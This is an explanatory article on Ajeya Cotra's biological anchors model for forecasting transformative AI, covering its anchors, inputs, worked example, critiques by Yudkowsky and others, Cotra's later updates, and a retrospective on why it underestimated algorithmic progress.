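Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges and added three other ways of guessing the requirement from biology. The table shows her weights and the central estimates given by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
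| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
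| None of these | The requirement is larger than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The weights are the ones given in *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Epoch AI swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights, but the neural-network anchors total 65% in both versions. Alexander later wrote of five anchors, though Cotra's report has six.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That much computation was already within reach in 2020, but no transformative AI had appeared. Cotra noted that babies learn from 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer examples than AI models do, and applying a penalty of that size raises the estimate to between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. She doubted even this version because she thought the penalty grew as models got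 larger.

The evolution anchor multiplies the roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds since the first neurons by 10<sup>20</sup> animals alive at a time and 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP per second per animal, about what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. It is included in case researchers have to repeat evolution's whole search. The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, which is easier than searching among the brains themselves. Alexander found this anchor especially strange because most of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence and a Japanese canopy plant's genome is fifty times as long as ours.

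Cotra expected sceptics to reply that the true requirement might be astronomically larger than any of these numbers. They could argue that there is no reason to think the algorithms of 2020 were even as efficient as evolution, so asking how much computation they would need is pointless. (Yudkowsky later attacked the biological comparison too, but he expected AI sooner.) Cotra thought it unreasonable to give the sceptics' objection more than a 50% chance of being right. She did not much trust AI experts' intuitions about what would be impossible with 10<sup>15</sup> times more computation, because they have no training in judging that. This is a good reason to doubt confident claims of impossibility, but it doesn't show that the objection should get 10% rather than 30%. The choice matters most for the chance of transformative AI this century, because any probability given to the objection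 lowers the forecast for every year.

### What a project can afford

Cotra used a single best guess for each of the three remaining inputs:

- **Price of computation.** It halves every two and a half years. Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, had once halved it every one to two years, but the recent pace was three to four, so she split the difference. She assumed that the price would stop falling after a millionfold drop. Computing had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in about 70 years, and she allowed half that many for the next 80.
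- **Spending.** The computation for GPT-3 or AlphaStar had cost $1 million to $10 million. Cotra extended the rapid growth of recent years to reach $1 billion in 2025, when she expected investors to start demanding real returns. Spending then doubles every two years until it approaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a figure she took from past megaprojects.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The computation needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years.

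The last of these came from two studies. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching a 2012 image-recognition system took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Katja Grace studied six areas of computing in 2013, and Christiano thought her results implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra lengthened these times because researchers can work directly on a benchmark they have already reached, but nobody can yet test improvements on a transformative model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and her estimate later proved far too pessimistic.

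### From one anchor to a date

The midpoint of the short-horizon anchor's range, on a logarithmic scale, is a horizon of about 32 seconds.

1. A model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters needs 1,700 × (3 × 10<sup>14</sup>)<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, data points.
2. At 32 seconds each, that is 2.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> subjective seconds, or more than 600 million years of experience.
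3. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, training takes about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. A dollar bought roughly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, so the bill would have been $2 quadrillion.
4. By 2025, prices have halved twice and $1 billion buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If algorithms also halve the requirement every two and a half years, it is down to about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>. The project falls short by a factor of 130,000, or 17 doublings.
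5. Cheaper chips then provide 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, for a total of 1.3. Seventeen doublings take 13 years, so training becomes affordable in about 2038.

Wiblin wondered why such uncertain inputs did not produce a range of dates covering thousands of years. Cotra explained that exponential trends can cross a range of requirements spanning 20 orders of magnitude in decades. At 1.3 doublings a year, a horizon 1,000 times longer delays the date by about eight years, or about 12 once spending has reached its ceiling. Making the model the same size as the brain, instead of ten times larger, brings the date forward by less than five years, so the disputed comparison between cameras and eyes matters less than it might seem.

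The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. On this view, if computation keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually have enough for AI, even if they have to simulate the whole of animal evolution. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that continued hardware progress was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model was still useful for calculating when AI would arrive if the assumptions held.

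The worked example supports Alexander, because spending grows at least 9,000-fold between 2020 and 2038, while chips become about 150 times cheaper and algorithms 150 times more efficient. Nostalgebraist's criticism applies better to the anchors that require the most compute. Even after the full millionfold fall in compute prices, $1 trillion would buy only 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, a millionth of what the evolution anchor requires. Without that fall, algorithms would have to improve a trillionfold to make up the difference.

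### The forecast and Cotra's own view

With all the anchors combined, the model's best-guess settings gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. In the interview, Cotra gave her own estimate as a 12–15% chance by 2036, a median of 2055 and a 70–80% chance this century. She said her median moved between 2050 and 2060 depending on how she felt about certain inputs that day. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled her 2020 conclusions as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

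According to Epoch AI, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 47% by 2050. A straight line between those figures gives about 20% by 2036. Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of very early dates, because obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that had enough computation. She also thought it understated the chance of late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her own guess for 2036 had been 20% or 25% before she began. Working on the model lowered her estimate but made the prospect feel more real to her. She had pictured AI as a sudden event that might or might not happen, and came to see it as an "onrushing tide" that would change the world long before her median date.

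Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that these probabilities were too confident. The model uses a full range of values for the training requirement but only one path each for prices, spending and algorithms, so it leaves out much of what could make AI arrive unusually early or late. Cotra had conceded this in the interview. She had run aggressive and conservative versions as well as her best guess, but said the proper method would be to model the uncertainty in every input.

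Changing the fixed values changes the date. If algorithms in the worked example halve the requirement every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, the date moves from 2038 to 2034. Hobbhahn's own settings in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gave medians of about 2032, 2036 and 2041. Alexander got about 2065 after changing the weights, slowing the fall in prices and cutting the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, even though he also made algorithms improve faster.

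## Yudkowsky's critique and how the forecast has fared

Hobbhahn and Alexander changed the forecast by changing its inputs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thought no choice of inputs could make it reliable. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through invented conversations, first with earlier forecasters such as Moravec and then with a character called "OpenPhil".

By his account, the date depends on three things:

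- how much computing power people can buy, which follows a fairly steady trend;
- how much they know about cognition and algorithms, which increases over time but is very hard to graph;
- how much computing power it takes to build AI at any given level of knowledge, about which he thought we know almost nothing.

The computing power needed for AI falls as knowledge grows, and AI becomes possible when the rising supply meets that requirement. Even a good graph of the supply isn't enough to predict when that will happen. Yudkowsky compared the problem to his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

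Cotra had used the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need. Yudkowsky answered that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seemed reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. Karnofsky, replying later that month, said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved with power use and had begun to see and to recognise speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thought AI had improved with computation in this way.

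The "OpenPhil" character points out that the model already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that researchers would find different methods that need less computation, rather than make the same methods slightly more efficient. He also tests the assumed rate of improvement against the past. If the computation needed had halved every two to three years, methods would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone with 50 times the computation could then have matched any achievement of 2021 using the techniques of 2006, when researchers were only starting to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep. This was a good objection, and the assumed rate turned out to be the model's least accurate input.

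Yudkowsky also thought 2050 too late because, as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way of building a mind needs less and less computation. He recalled somebody calculating in about 2006 that AI would take 10<sup>43</sup> operations, the total for all brains in evolutionary history. Researchers then learned to train large networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. He estimated that this cut the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, and he expected more such changes within three decades. He declined to name a median year, but admitted that he behaved as if it were well before 2050.

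### An upper bound or a best guess

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the forecast's purpose. It estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, AI will arrive sooner, so a new method appearing before 2050 would not refute the forecast. On this reading, the forecast is a soft upper bound on the date rather than a precise prediction. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, though she still treated her probabilities as a rough central estimate to allow for delays.

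Yudkowsky had already answered this defence in his essay. The expensive route gives an upper bound only if it works, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level expected of GPT-4. The essay's "OpenPhil" character objects that if the route might fail, the forecast could be too early as well as too late, so Yudkowsky can't also call it a predictable overestimate. Yudkowsky granted that there was "some justice to that". He replied that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about the date, and that he thinks 2050 is too late because of his own understanding of AI.

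Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. He also doubted that a new paradigm would take over by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs. He and Yudkowsky disagreed on the factual question of how far existing methods would scale.

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date because it was 30 years away. Charles Platt had observed decades earlier that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. These differences show that the method doesn't always lead to a 30-year forecast, and that the result depends heavily on who uses it.

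Yudkowsky advised people to adopt plans that would work with no more than two years' warning. This is awkward for a foundation that expected its most effective spending to come five to ten years before transformative AI, because on his view the foundation could not tell when that period had begun.

### Cotra brings her dates forward

In August 2022, Cotra put her median forecast for transformative AI at about 2040, ten years earlier than her median two years before. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

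The main reason was that she now thought a model could be transformative if it automated most of the research and engineering in machine learning. She had previously imagined that it would need to do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do. If the field were ten years from building such an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as productive would shorten the wait to one year.

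Cotra also thought models could learn this kind of work from frequent feedback. She had expected transformative models to need long training horizons so that they could learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She still saw little evidence that this ability could be trained without a lot of compute, but a model that improves AI software might not need it. It could study the enormous amount of existing code, make many small changes and quickly test which ones helped. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that simply scaling language models to about the size of a brain would be enough. Their horizon is about one second, while her short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds. In her formula, the shorter horizon cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 32, or five doublings, which is almost four years of growth at her model's rate of 1.3 doublings a year.

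She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed, which is worth another two and a half years. Progress in deep learning had not stalled, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She expected income from early AI products to pay for faster research.

Some evidence, however, suggested that AI would take longer. Companies had been slower than Cotra expected to turn language models into useful products. And in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed slower growth, so her brain-sized model now needed more data. One commenter thought it strange that learning to train models more efficiently should delay AI. A model of a given size does need more data than before, but reaching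 a given level of performance takes less compute, because a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one.

Another commenter noticed that Cotra's estimated chance of transformative AI arriving fell from nearly 4% a year before 2040 to 1% a year afterwards. Cotra explained that spending on training was rising rapidly from a low base and could not keep rising that fast for decades. If the rapid growth ended without transformative AI, the chance in each later year would be lower.

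She has since shortened her timelines further. In a later exchange she gave a 25% chance by 2028, and a median of 2031 or 2032, for a milestone weaker than transformative AI. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and still progress at least three-quarters as fast, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the world's best expert in every field. Her median forecast was that the longest task a model could complete half the time would be one that takes a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

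### What the 2020 model got wrong

In a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander returned to the original forecast and asked why a model with such good premises had produced a date that now looked about 20 years too late. He relied on other people's measurements. In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020–2025 and its projections for the next few years, and Alexander applied most of that comparison to Cotra's model.

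Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about spending and the price of computation. But they assumed that algorithmic progress would make each unit of computation go about 1.3 times as far every year, and Epoch AI put the figure at 3.0. Alexander explained that Cotra's main source tracked progress on matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. He said this was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, and that progress on harder tasks had been much faster.

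Growth compounds, so the error had a large effect. Effective compute is the computation available multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 / log<sub>10</sub> *g* years. Alexander put the forecast's growth at 3.6-fold a year, which closes the gap in about 22 years. Epoch AI's figure was 10.7, combining 3.6-fold growth in computation with 3.0-fold growth in efficiency, which closes it in about 12. (The forecast's 3.6 already includes algorithmic gains, unlike Epoch AI's.) Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. The table shows that correcting algorithmic progress alone removes most of the error.

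| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast, as Alexander gives it | 3.6 | 22 |
| The forecast with algorithmic progress corrected to 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 | 12 |

The growth rates were not the only problem with Cotra's model. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed a reader's criticism of her estimate that AI models were less efficient than the brain. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that she had based it largely on comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. These have little to do with the AI methods of 2020, and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model uses the result to set the computing requirement for 2020, and reduces it from there. If Cotra had applied the result to 2000 instead, halving the requirement every two and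 a half years would have made it about 250 times smaller by 2020. Better data on growth can't correct the starting point, which Yudkowsky had also said nobody knew.

### Task lengths and later forecasts

METR's task lengths are another measure of progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, the longest that METR had reported when Cotra made her January forecasts was just under five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Alexander wrote in February that models were about to reach one day.

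Alexander took METR's results to rule out Cotra's shortest training horizon, because models could already do tasks much longer than a few seconds. But this confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person, while Cotra's effective horizon is how long a model waits for feedback in training. A model that learns from frequent feedback may still be able to complete long tasks, as Karnofsky had suggested and Cotra came to expect.

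Later forecasters still use effective compute but estimate how much is needed in other ways. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explained that it uses METR's task lengths to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, which is much less demanding than Cotra's transformative AI.

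### What events have shown so far

Events have supported Cotra's claim that progress would be measurable. Alexander counted only two breaks in the trends, a jump in the size of training runs around 2010 and a jump in task length around 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation while answering. Yudkowsky's guess that a scaled-up GPT would stall near GPT-4 looks wrong as a forecast of where deep learning would stop, but it was about the exact GPT design and the training methods of 2021, and developers have changed both.

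Yudkowsky was closer on dates. Alexander credited him with reasoning that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because people invented something better. Yudkowsky's essay does allow for the first possibility. He wrote that if gradient descent was still the method when AI arrived, this would be because AI had arrived early, probably before 2040. But an argument that covers both cases gives little indication of which to expect, and transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so nobody's date has yet been confirmed.

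Whether the paradigm has changed depends on what counts as a change. Alexander did not think the 2024 jump was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky had written that even a modest advance within deep learning, such as a better way to train a large network in separate pieces, would void the calculation if it made the computing power needed for training halve faster than every two years. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold improvement a year, that requirement halves about every eight months. By that standard the calculation failed, although forecasters can still use the same model with the right rate. Cotra's experience is consistent with Yudkowsky's objection that nobody could know the rate in advance.

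### Did the forecast steer the foundation?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had believed, on poor grounds, that AI was 30 or more years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity, and that these beliefs had controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had held real power over the money before ChatGPT came out, and said that merely letting staff disagree would not count.

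Several commenters disputed his account. One wrote that many staff had expected AI within 30 years and had put the risk above 10%. This commenter added that many also thought worlds with early, dangerous AI were easier to influence, and had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety funding had targeted those worlds. Another, who had worked on Davidson's model, said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. That timing counts against the suspicion that the foundation took short timelines seriously only once everyone else did.

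Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He wrote that when funders think the danger is remote and pay for research just in case, the resulting papers tend to do more harm than good. He also said that the foundation's contest for essays challenging its views had given all the prize money to arguments for later dates and lower risk.

Others questioned whether Yudkowsky's own record was better. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Cotra had predicted billion-dollar training runs for 2025. Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) still predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2030 would cost $100 million. Yudkowsky answered that it was better to say "I don't know" than "a bunch of wrong stuff".

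The commenters offered recollections, but a grant-by-grant account of the budget would be better evidence. The foundation had made AI a priority in 2016 because it saw a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so it did not need an early median forecast to act. Yudkowsky rejected this defence, comparing it to telling passengers on a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance it will sink within a week. By Cotra's own account, timelines also affected AI's share of money and senior attention, and few of her colleagues knew enough to challenge her estimate. A median 20 years too late could therefore have made the foundation's commitment smaller or slower, though nobody in the discussion showed by how much.
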